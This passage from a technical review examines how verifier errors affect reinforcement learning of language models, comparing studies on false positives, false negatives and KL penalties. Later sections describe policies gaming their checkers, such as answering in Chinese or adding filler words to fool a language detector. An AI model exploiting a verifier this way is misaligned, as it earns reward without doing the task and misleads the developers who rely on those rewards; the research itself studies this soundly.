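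The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the problems. Clean training raised this to 20.8%, and training at J = 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. At J = 0.3, accuracy rose to 16.0% or 14.6%, depending on which kind of error the verifier made. At J = 0, accuracy barely changed, ending at 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

The theory predicts the change of direction at J = 0, but not the size of the collapse. At J = −0.1 the signal is only about a tenth as strong as a clean one, so the equation predicts a slow decline, yet the policy collapsed almost completely. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses that ran past the length limit may be part of the cause. These responses automatically got a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

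The experiment doesn't settle whether verifier errors only slow training or also lower the accuracy it eventually reaches. The run at J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the clean run's improvement, but its accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the end point.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested more models, using Dr. GRPO on GSM8K (primary-school maths problems) and MATH (competition problems). In every noisy setting, the false-negative rate was 10 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. The table gives final accuracy in percent, scored without verifier errors.

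| J | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Qwen3-4B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74.3 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| 0.8 | 71.1 | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 39.7 | 51.0 | 39.5 |
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 53.0 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | 62.2 | 50.2 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 24.9 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 35.0 | – | – | – |

On GSM8K, accuracy falls steadily as J falls, by up to 30.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On MATH, the same error rates (J = 0.3) lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B, although the two models had almost the same accuracy after clean training. J therefore predicts the direction of learning much better than it predicts how much accuracy a model loses.

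Hou found smaller losses in accuracy on GSM8K. Training OLMo-2 1B, an open model, for 80 steps with clean rewards raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of marks flipped (J = 0.8), two runs achieved 91% and 106% of that gain, so the loss was too small to measure. With 30% flipped (J = 0.4), two runs had achieved 61% and 83% of the clean gain by step 60, measured on a different set of questions.

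The same verifier did much worse when Hou used it to choose among finished answers. He sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and used the verifier to pick one. Accuracy was 77.2% with a perfect verifier, 53.1% with 10% of its marks flipped, and 28.7% with 30% flipped. A single false positive can decide which answer is picked, whereas in training each mark contributes a small part of one update among many, so random errors can average out.

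### Flipping whole groups

Some of the most encouraging results come from experiments that flip all the rewards in a group together. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions in maths training. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% accuracy, compared with 75.85% after clean training.

Plesner and colleagues studied group flips in more detail with Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the set of basic Python problems. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that the program passed. Each time a prompt came up, the researchers reversed the test results of all 16 rollouts together with a fixed probability. They ran three to six seeds per setting and averaged two evaluations late in training.

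| Groups flipped | J | Change in mean reward from clean training (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At 40% flips, the policy was less reliable but could still find solutions. At its best checkpoint, a single program passed all three tests 75.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but the chance that at least one of 16 programs passed was 89.4% in both cases. This is consistent with delayed learning, in which the policy can produce correct programs but hasn't yet made them likely enough. The evidence is weak because there were only two runs per setting.

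Group flips are a mild form of noise because, at a 10% flip rate, 90% of groups still produce a clean update. If each of the 16 marks in a group had its own 10% chance of flipping, only about 19% of groups would have no errors. Plesner and colleagues also tested individual flips. Qwen3-8B finished at a reward of 0.863 with individual flips, 0.883 with group flips and 0.884 with clean training. GLM4-9B, a model from another family, finished at 0.835, 0.895 and 0.884, respectively. Both models did worse with individual flips, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

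Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so a prompt with reversed rewards in one pass through the data would usually have correct rewards in the next. A real checker's systematic errors recur on every pass, so these results don't show that training tolerates a checker that is wrong on the same 20% of prompts every time.

### Gains that don't come from the verifier

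*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models got better at maths even when training rewarded responses at random. A random verifier has J = 0, so its rewards carry no information about correctness and the improvement must come from something else. If such a model also does well with 40% of its rewards flipped, that may be only weak evidence that training tolerates errors. Plesner and colleagues left mathematics out of their experiments partly because earlier studies disagreed about how noise affects Qwen models in that domain. They cite a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), who argue that noise does hurt these models.

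Random rewards can still change a policy systematically through clipping and formatting. Plesner and colleagues show that with half of the groups flipped, the expected update is zero while the policy stays within the clipping limits but can pull the policy back once it has moved outside them. Their training setup also subtracted 0.25 for a response without a code block, and they never flipped this penalty. With half of the groups flipped, the policy's best reward still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training, although the reward later fell sharply. Hou rewarded OLMo-2 only for using the required answer format, which produced 16% to 30% of the gain from clean training.

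A noisy run is therefore most informative when compared with a run at J = 0 on the same model and task. Rad and colleagues included such a run, and it gained only 0.6 points, so these side effects are unlikely to explain most of their improvement at higher J. The side effects are a greater concern for the Qwen2.5-7B result from Lv and colleagues, because they trained a Qwen2.5 model on mathematics.

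### Can more compute make up for errors?

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for verifier errors, as it should if errors only slow learning. In experiments on GSM8K with two small Qwen2.5 models, the researchers added false positives and false negatives to the rewards and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. More rollouts helped, but with sharply diminishing returns, and even a substantial increase did not bring accuracy up to the level reached without the added errors.

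This counts against Rad and colleagues' expectation that either more rollouts or more steps would speed up progress. It is weaker evidence against their equation, which does not include group size. Larger groups give a more precise estimate of the average update, and fewer of them have the same reward for every rollout. But the average update is still smaller with a noisy verifier than with a clean one, however precisely it is estimated, and only more steps can make up the difference. A fair test of "rate, not fate" would train the noisy policy for several times as many steps as the clean one.

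If training stops before a run with verifier errors catches up with the clean run, the delay leaves it with lower accuracy. The gap is small if the clean run's accuracy has already levelled off, but the same delay produces a much larger gap if accuracy is still climbing steeply. This may partly explain why verifier errors with similar values of J lowered accuracy by 2 points in one experiment and by more than 10 in another.

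### How a KL penalty makes the loss permanent

With a KL penalty, a run with random verifier errors levels off at lower performance than a run without them, however long it trains. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, usually the model that training started from, and the pull grows as the policy moves away. Training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. Random errors weaken the push but leave the penalty unchanged, so training settles closer to the reference model.

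El Mansouri and colleagues derive the balance point for a version of GRPO that fully solves the penalized problem at each iteration. In terms of log-odds, their result is

log-odds(final accuracy) = log-odds(reference accuracy) + J / (β × σ_noisy)

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ_noisy takes its value at the final accuracy. They prove that random errors always lower the final accuracy, though it stays above the reference model's as long as J is positive.

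For example, suppose the reference model solves a prompt 20% of the time and β is 1. Training with a perfect verifier settles at about 68% accuracy. Training with the verifier that has a 10% FPR and a 20% FNR settles at about 50%, and further training doesn't close the gap. A weaker penalty makes the loss in accuracy much smaller. With β = 0.25, training with the same noisy verifier reaches over 99% accuracy.

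El Mansouri and colleagues' correction for verifier errors fits this explanation. It subtracts the FPR from each reward and divides the result by J. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels the FPR term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the strength of the rewards relative to the penalty. At J = 0.3, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.2% to 68.3%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to verifier errors. For Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.7, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, higher than the 65.7% from clean training. They suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer, but it's also possible that stronger rewards relative to the penalty would have helped the clean run.

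A KL penalty can't explain every loss, because Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both trained without one. The penalty also helps when the verifier is worse than chance (J < 0). In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a policy trained with such a verifier and no penalty ends up always wrong. Any penalty stops the decline before accuracy reaches zero, though a weak one may stop it only just short of that.

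## When errors are random, which kind costs more?

Experiments that compare random false positives and false negatives at the same J disagree about which does more damage. In theory, false positives do more damage while most of the policy's responses are wrong, and false negatives do more once most are right. This explains some of the published results but not all of them.

### What the experiments found

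In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, two verifiers had J = 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct programs and made no other errors, and training with it raised accuracy from 12.8% to 16.0%. The other accepted 70% of incorrect programs and made no other errors, and training with it raised accuracy only to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey that false positives do more harm at equal J, but cite only this experiment. The results table doesn't show how much the five runs in each setting varied, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

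*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite, that false negatives lower accuracy faster. For each of the two Qwen2.5 models they trained on GSM8K, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers tried every combination of six false-positive rates and six false-negative rates between 0 and 50%, with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. That made 108 runs per model, one for each setting. They then fitted an equation to the final accuracies, which for the larger model is

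accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565 FPR + 0.577 FNR − 0.936 FPR² − 1.052 FNR² − 1.978 FPR × FNR + 0.0344 log₂(rollouts)

The equation gives little support to the headline claim. The coefficients for the two error rates are nearly the same, and the squared terms are close to −(FPR + FNR)², so predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on FPR + FNR, which is 1 − J. If the verifier makes only one kind of error, at a rate of 50%, the equation predicts accuracy 2.3 points lower with false negatives than with false positives, and at a rate of 10% it predicts no difference.

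The equation also predicts that moderate noise helps. The researchers highlight a peak at a false-positive rate of about 30% with no false negatives, and suggest that false positives may regularize training while false negatives only hurt. But the equation also peaks at a false-negative rate of about 27% with no false positives. The published coefficients put these peaks 8.5 and 7.9 points, respectively, above the accuracy with a perfect verifier. Both may be artefacts of the fit. At J = 0 the equation predicts a loss of 42 points, and a quadratic that falls that steeply at one end can easily rise too high in the middle. The researchers advise caution about the false-positive peak because each setting had only one run.

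For the smaller model, the order reverses, and false positives do more harm. Its equation predicts an accuracy loss of 14.1 points from 50% false positives alone and 9.7 points from 50% false negatives alone. The difference shrinks to about 1 point if each run is scored by its best accuracy instead of its final accuracy.

Egashira and colleagues found that false positives lowered accuracy more in one model and false negatives lowered it more in another. In some of their arithmetic runs, they marked a fixed share of correct answers as wrong or a fixed share of incorrect answers as right. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent.

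| Random error in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20% false positives | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 20% false negatives | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| 50% false positives | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| 50% false negatives | 84.1 | 80.0 |

False positives reduce Qwen's performance more than false negatives do at both error rates. For OLMo, false negatives do slightly more harm at 20% and much more at 50%, where the difference is 7.4 points. Sampling more answers doesn't close that gap. OLMo's chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right was 87.0% after training with 50% false negatives and 92.8% with 50% false positives.

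### A grid that cannot tell the two errors apart

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each from 5% to 50%. These include ten pairs of runs with the two rates swapped. The run with more false negatives scored higher in six pairs and lower in three, and one pair tied. For example, the best reward was 0.888 with 50% false negatives and 30% false positives, and 0.864 with the rates swapped. With 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, the best reward was 0.860, and with those rates swapped it was 0.886.

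It would be natural to read this as weak evidence that false positives cost more, but Plesner and colleagues show that their design could not have detected such a difference. They made two random decisions for each group of rollouts. One decision, with a probability equal to the FNR, turned every passed test in the group into a failure. The other, with a probability equal to the FPR, turned every failed test into a pass. There are four possible outcomes:

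- If neither happens, the group produces its normal, clean update.
- If only the false-negative decision takes effect, every test fails. All the rewards are equal and there is no update.
- If only the false-positive decision takes effect, every test passes, and again there is no update.
- If both take effect, passes and failures trade places and every advantage changes sign.

A group therefore keeps its clean advantages with probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR), has them reversed with probability FNR × FPR, and loses them otherwise. Swapping the two rates changes none of these probabilities, a property called swap invariance. For example, if one rate is 50% and the other is 15%, 42.5% of groups keep their clean advantages, 7.5% have them reversed and 50% give no update, regardless of which rate is the FNR.

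The penalty for a missing code block, which the researchers left uncorrupted, makes almost no difference. It produces a small update toward correct formatting in groups that would otherwise produce no update, but this effect is practically the same for both kinds of error. The differences between mirrored runs, which reach 2.6 points, are therefore mostly chance variation between runs with equivalent noise. The whole difference that Rad and colleagues found between false positives and false negatives is half as large as the biggest of these, although theirs is averaged over five runs and so is less affected by chance.

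Swap invariance depends on the errors affecting the whole group at once. When each rollout has its own chance of an error, false positives change only the marks of wrong answers and false negatives change only the marks of right ones. The effect of each kind of error then depends on how many right and wrong answers the group contains.

### Why the policy's accuracy matters

Two verifiers with the same J can still produce a different average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses. In Rad and colleagues' theory that gap is J/σ, and σ depends on q, the share of all responses that the verifier accepts:

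σ = √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the verifier reward, FPR + J × accuracy.

Rad and colleagues don't use these formulas to compare the two errors, but we can do so for their two verifiers at J = 0.3 and a policy that is right 13% of the time, close to their model's accuracy before training. The verifier with only false negatives accepts 0.3 × 13% = 3.9% of responses. Its σ is 0.194, so the gap is 0.3/0.194 = 1.55. The verifier with only false positives accepts 70% + 3.9% = 73.9% of responses. Its σ is 0.439, so the gap is 0.3/0.439 = 0.68, less than half as large.

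The difference arises because every response the first verifier accepts is correct, compared with only about 18% of those the second accepts. GRPO gives the largest advantages to responses that receive the rarer verdict in their group. When a weak policy is trained with a false-negative verifier, the rarer verdict is acceptance, so the largest advantages go only to correct responses.

At 87% accuracy, the positions are exactly reversed. The false-positive verifier now gives the rare mark, rejecting only 3.9% of responses, all of them wrong. At 50% accuracy, the gap is the same for both verifiers.

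| Accuracy | False negatives only, large groups | False positives only, large groups | False negatives only, groups of eight | False positives only, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 87% | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The last two columns show that small groups remove most of the difference. At 13% accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives rejects all eight responses in 73% of groups, and those groups produce no update. Counting them as zero halves the average gap, and the ratio between the two verifiers falls from about 2.3 to 1.25. For any pair of error rates, swapping the two changes the average gap by at most about 43% in groups of eight and 7% in groups of four, and has no effect in groups of two.

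Even when the average updates are similar, one verifier's updates can be much noisier. At 13% accuracy, 27% of groups of eight produce an update with the false-negative verifier and 91% with the false-positive one. The false-positive verifier therefore spreads a slightly smaller total signal over more than three times as many updates. The most extreme case is a prompt that the policy never solves. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers will accept some answers and reject others in 94% of groups on that prompt, and each resulting update reinforces a random selection of wrong answers over the rest. A verifier with only false negatives rejects every answer, so the prompt produces no update. On a prompt that the policy always solves, only false negatives can occur, so they cause the useless updates.

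Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so the average gap is the same for both verifiers at any accuracy, but the useless updates remain.

### What happens late in training

Rad and colleagues support their ordering with a theoretical result about the end of training, but the result favours the other side. They ask how fast the policy's error probability p shrinks as it approaches zero. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer (FNR = 0), then after many steps t

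p ≈ 4 / (η² J t²)

where η is the learning rate. If it sometimes does, then

p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (η J t)

A verifier that makes only false-positive errors (FNR = 0) should produce a better policy in the long run, because the policy's error then shrinks with 1/t², much faster than 1/t. When the policy is nearly always right, there are few wrong answers for the verifier to accept by mistake. Its marks become nearly uniform, and dividing by their small standard deviation strengthens the remaining signal. False negatives, however, keep occurring no matter how good the policy becomes. Rad and colleagues cite this result to support their finding that false negatives are more tolerable, but their model never exceeded 21% accuracy, far below the near-perfect accuracy the result describes.

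The faster rate also assumes very large groups. With eight rollouts per group, the average gap can't exceed √7 × J, about 2.6 × J, so the strengthening eventually stops and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t for both verifiers. The false-positive verifier keeps an advantage, but a much smaller one.

The symmetry around 50% also determines the accuracy at which one run overtakes the other. According to the equation, two runs that start at 13% accuracy with swapped false-positive and false-negative rates take the same time to reach 87%. In general, two such runs that start at accuracy a meet again at 1 − a. The run with more false negatives leads until they meet, when the other overtakes it. An experimenter who stops before that point could therefore rank the two runs in the opposite order from one who stops after it.

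### How well does this explain the results?

The account best fits Rad and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy stayed low throughout and false positives did more harm. It also roughly matches the size of each effect. For groups of eight at 13% accuracy, the calculated signal is 33% of the clean run's with false negatives and 27% with false positives. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the clean run's gain.

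The results for the two GSM8K models also fit this pattern in direction. According to the fitted equations, the smaller model reached about 40% to 53% accuracy with a perfect verifier, depending on the number of rollouts. Noise lowered its accuracy, and false positives did so more than false negatives. The larger model reached 61% to 68% and lost slightly more from false negatives. But the point where two runs meet again depends on their starting accuracy as well as their final accuracy, and an equation that predicts an 8-point gain from noise isn't reliable for differences of 2 points.

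Egashira and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction well. Their models started at about 21% accuracy (Qwen) and 16% (OLMo), so the false-positive and false-negative runs should meet at about 79% and 84%, and false negatives should do more harm after that. For OLMo, they did. For Qwen, both noisy runs finished above 79% at the 50% error rate, yet false positives lowered accuracy by 1.9 points more. The 7.4-point difference for OLMo is also much larger than predicted, because these runs used groups of four, in which swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates changes the average gap by at most 7%.

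Useless updates could account for some of OLMo's loss. OLMo gets 93.5% of answers right after clean training, so it probably solves many prompts on every attempt, and false negatives would cause useless updates on all of those prompts. Nobody has tested this explanation on these runs, and it would predict the wrong order for Qwen, though the Qwen difference is small enough that it may be due to chance.

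| Experiment | Accuracy during training | Costlier error in theory | Costlier error in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, J = 0.3 | 13% to 16% | false positives | false positives, by 1.3 points |
| GSM8K, 0.5B model | up to about 53% | false positives | false positives, by 4.4 points at 50% error |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | up to about 68% | depends on the starting accuracy | false negatives, by 2.3 points at 50% error |
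| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo | 16% to 87% | nearly equal | false negatives, by 7.4 points at 50% error |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen | 21% to 84% | nearly equal | false positives, by 1.9 points at 50% error |
| Plesner and colleagues | 49% to 91% (mean reward) | no difference, by design | no consistent order |

The theory is also hard to compare with the experiments because it applies to one prompt at a time, whereas the experimental results are averages over many. A policy with an average accuracy of 13% may solve a few prompts nearly always and the rest never. False negatives would then harm training on the easy prompts, false positives would harm it on the impossible ones, and the total harm would depend on how many prompts of each kind there are.

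Plesner and colleagues say that a fair comparison needs similar responses for both verifiers and an intervention that separates the two errors. Flipping marks independently for each rollout would meet the second condition. To test the role of accuracy, an experimenter could introduce each error separately on a set of hard prompts and a set of easy ones, using several seeds for each and groups larger than eight. If the account is right, false positives should do more harm on the hard set and false negatives on the easy one.

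The existing experiments therefore don't show that false positives are generally worse than false negatives when errors are random. Evidence that false positives are worse would have to come from systematic errors, which a policy can learn to avoid or exploit.

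## Why does rejecting correct answers mostly slow learning?

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, a policy earns rewards only for correct answers. False negatives withhold some of those rewards, which slows learning and shifts the policy towards the forms of answer that the verifier accepts. They can also limit the accuracy the policy reaches, mainly on prompts where the verifier rejects every correct answer that the policy is likely to write.

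### Why the maximum reward requires correct answers

When the FPR is 0, the relation between verifier reward and oracle reward becomes

verifier reward = (1 − FNR) × oracle reward

so the verifier reward can't exceed the policy's accuracy. A verifier reward of 0.8 means that at least 80% of the responses are correct, whichever correct answers the verifier happens to reject. A policy that earns the maximum reward of 1 is right every time.

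Unlike false negatives, false positives can raise the probability that a response is accepted above the probability that it is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Training maximizes the probability of acceptance, so a wrong response that the verifier accepts counts as much as a correct one, and a policy can earn the maximum reward while giving wrong answers.

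The argument that false negatives mostly slow learning depends on two further conditions. For each prompt, the verifier must accept at least one correct response, or no policy can earn the reward. The policy must also sometimes sample such a response, because training can only reinforce responses the policy produces.

Some real checkers have almost no false positives, such as the rule-based one that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi give its false-negative rate as 10.4%, but that figure is a share of all 500 answers, so the rate among correct answers is higher.

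### What false negatives do to the updates

Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, two written as fractions and two as decimals, and the verifier accepts only fractions. A perfect verifier would give the correct responses an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. This verifier gives the two fractions +1.73 and the two decimals −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. The four correct responses still average +0.58, so the update favours correct answers over wrong ones, though less strongly than it should, and it also favours fractions over decimals.

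In large groups with no false positives, the average advantage of a correct response is

(1 − accuracy) × (1 − FNR) / σ

The average advantage of correct responses is positive unless the verifier rejects every correct answer or the policy is already always right. Features that correct responses share, such as sound arithmetic, therefore tend to become more likely, even though the update makes some correct responses less likely.

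The preference for fractions also lowers the false-negative rate, because the policy writes fewer decimals for the checker to reject. If false negatives are random, the policy can't reduce them by changing its answer format.

Until the policy adapts, many groups produce no update because the verifier accepts none of their answers. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time and writes four rollouts per group, 41% of groups contain no correct answer. If the verifier also rejects half of the correct answers, 66% of groups contain no accepted answer.

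Accuracy can also fall before training reaches the maximum. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time when it writes decimals and 70% of the time when it writes fractions. Switching to fractions raises its verifier reward from 0 to 0.7 but lowers its accuracy by 20 points. Further training can make up the loss if the policy can learn to be as accurate with fractions as with decimals and the run lasts long enough.

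### Planted false negatives in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic false negatives on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The sums had three to six terms and came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning tasks. Because a program can compute the exact answer, the researchers knew the oracle reward and both error rates throughout training.

The researchers trained two base models (models without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts per problem, so the models could not memorize answers. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. They tested each trained model on 500 other problems, with 16 answers per problem.

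The task meets the sampling condition unusually well. Before training, Qwen got at least one of 16 answers right on 86.2% of the problems, and OLMo did so on 75.8%, so there were plenty of correct responses to reinforce.

One planted rule rejected correct answers if the response contained the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation, which was the most common formatting pattern in clean training. Another rule rejected correct answers if the response lacked the marker. The table shows, in percent, the accuracy of a single answer after training and the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right.

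| False negatives in training | Qwen, one answer | Qwen, any of 16 | OLMo, one answer | OLMo, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| correct answers with the marker | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| correct answers without the marker | 85.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |

On single answers, three of the four runs with a format rule finished within half a point of clean training. When the verifier rejected answers with the marker, the policy first unlearned the marker and then improved at arithmetic. This rule lowered OLMo's score by 0.5 points, whereas random false negatives at a 50% rate lowered it by 13.5. A likely reason is that the systematic errors mostly stopped once OLMo dropped the marker, while the random ones kept discouraging correct answers until the end of training.

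The exception is OLMo under the reverse rule, which finished 8.9 points below clean training. It may have needed more time. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end of a run, so a policy that starts improving late must do so in smaller steps. The required format may also have suited OLMo less well. The final scores are compatible with either explanation, so they don't show that learning was only delayed in this run.

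A much harsher rule rejected every correct answer that langdetect, a language-detection library, classified as English. The FNR started close to 1. If one correct answer in a hundred had been in another language, a policy with 20% accuracy would have earned about one reward per 512 rollouts, or two training steps. Qwen nevertheless learned to get rewards by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that made langdetect misclassify its answers. The FNR then fell quickly and accuracy rose, after a longer delay than under the format rules. If langdetect had classified all of a policy's answers as English, the policy would have earned no rewards and learned nothing.

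Egashira and colleagues saw broadly the same delay with two other training algorithms (Dr. GRPO and SAPO), with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They were able to train the largest model for only 250 steps, and its delayed runs ended further below the clean run, as expected if they had not had time to catch up.

False negatives could do more harm when the verifier also accepted wrong answers. One set of runs combined the English rule with a rule that accepted responses containing the word "Certainly". Qwen's learning was still only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing the word. OLMo collapsed completely. Rewards no longer went only to correct answers, and rejecting nearly all of OLMo's correct answers did not change that.

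### False negatives from an ordinary checker

Xu and colleagues studied training with Prime Verifier, the rule-based checker whose rejections they had audited. They measured prompt efficiency, the share of prompts in a batch that produce an update because some rollouts earn a reward and others don't.

False negatives reduced prompt efficiency most early in training. Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of prompts, but that fell to 35% when language models re-marked the same rollouts. On the 15% of prompts that accounted for the drop, the policy had succeeded at least once and received no reward for it. The difference in prompt efficiency narrowed later in training.

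To measure how false negatives affect training, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems prone to them. One run used Prime Verifier alone, and another added TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the answers Prime Verifier rejects. The run with TinyV improved faster and finished with higher average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
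| MATH500 | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the 2.6-point difference comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because their answers are hard to check. The two runs averaged 49.5% and 49.7% on the other three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 57.17% to 59.97%, and HardVerify-Math again accounted for more than half of the gain. The false negatives seem to have lowered scores mostly on the kind of problem where they occurred.

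The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of false negatives. TinyV may also accept some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported. The researchers also scored the three standard benchmarks with Prime Verifier itself, so the scores could miss improvements when correct answers are in forms it rejects. Gupta and Joshi classify the result as a delay followed by lower final performance, but a longer run with Prime Verifier might have narrowed the gap.

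Training only on easy-to-check problems produced lower scores than training on hard-to-check problems with uncorrected false negatives. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a dataset with simple answers that rules can verify reliably. The model averaged 49.18%, compared with 51.82% after training on the hard-to-check problems, and scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.64%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that training on a relevant problem helps even if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers.

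Xu and colleagues also give a proof that false negatives slow learning, but it adds little to the experiments. They measure learning by the KL divergence between successive policies, which shows how far a policy has moved but not whether it has moved towards correct answers. One step of the proof works only if the policies trained with and without false negatives gain equally in success probability in an update, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the policy trained with false negatives learns more slowly.

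### When false negatives limit accuracy

A verifier may reject every correct answer to some prompts. Egashira and colleagues argue that if it rejects every answer in one domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, because it provides no useful signal. Gupta and Joshi list this among the effects of false negatives on training, but Egashira and colleagues present it as an argument, not an experimental result. The argument is sound for training on that domain alone. If training includes other domains, the policy may still improve on the rejected one through skills it learns from the others.

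The wording a verifier accepts can also be nearly impossible to guess. Xu and colleagues give the example of an answer key that reads "Any odd number of participants", where the model answered "odd". Even if a policy found the exact wording, it would not help on the next problem. Cai and colleagues describe an easier case, in which a checker rejected 0.028672 because the key had 448/15625. A policy can learn to prefer fractions because that habit earns reward on many problems.

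Egashira and colleagues added only verifier rules that a model could satisfy on every prompt with one change of format or language. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about verifiers whose errors a model would have to avoid in a different way on each problem.

A wrong answer key is worse than a false negative because it makes the checker reject every correct answer to the prompt and accept the wrong answer in the key. The policy can then earn the maximum reward by giving that wrong answer, so the argument from maximum reward doesn't apply.

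Even format errors can lower scores substantially within a fixed amount of training. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Cai and colleagues with format-dependent false negatives, in which the policy scored 20.4 without a correction and 31.2 with one. If training with an error-free verifier would have done at least as well as the corrected run, the false negatives lowered the score by at least 10.8 points, more than in any of the format experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

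The hardest problems are the most vulnerable to false negatives because the policy rarely solves them. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o judging without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest. The researchers sampled 5,000 correct responses at each difficulty level, and defined difficulty by how often 15 models solved each problem.

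Verifiers without a reference answer often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the response. On hard problems, their answer is more likely to be wrong, so they reject correct responses that disagree with it. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for such mistakes and found them in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems.

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time and writes answers in groups of eight. About 34% of groups contain a correct answer. If the verifier rejects 49% of correct answers, only 19% of groups contain an accepted one, so the policy loses almost half its opportunities to learn from the problem. Reformatting an answer probably won't help if the verifier has reached a different one. On the easiest problems, where the verifier rejects only 0.6% of correct answers, training would hardly change. Average accuracy could therefore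 look good while the policy falls behind on hard problems.

Verifiers without a reference answer also produce false positives, and on hard problems the combined errors can leave little signal. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of incorrect responses rejected, and equals (1 + J)/2. On hard maths problems, it levelled off at around 0.65 as verifiers became more capable, so J was about 0.3. On hard natural-language reasoning problems, it was below 0.5, so J was negative. If those errors were random, training on these problems would make the policy worse.

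Answer checkers don't need to solve the problem, so they avoid this particular failure, though complicated answers can still defeat their rules.

### Changes in style

A policy can recover its accuracy and still become less useful. Few users would want Qwen's Chinese answers or OLMo's answers with repetitive filler, but both earned the full oracle reward because the oracle only compared the final number with the correct one. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case from another study, in which policies learned to append an answer box to pass Math-Verify.

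If the designer also wants an explanation in English, a Chinese response counts as incorrect. A verifier that accepts it then makes a false-positive error, which the policy has learned to exploit.

A change of style alone can also raise the verifier reward. If a policy is right 90% of the time but writes half of its correct answers in a form that the verifier rejects, its reward is 0.45. If it stops using that form, its reward doubles to 0.90, even though it solves no more problems.

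## Why can accepting wrong answers teach the model to exploit the verifier?

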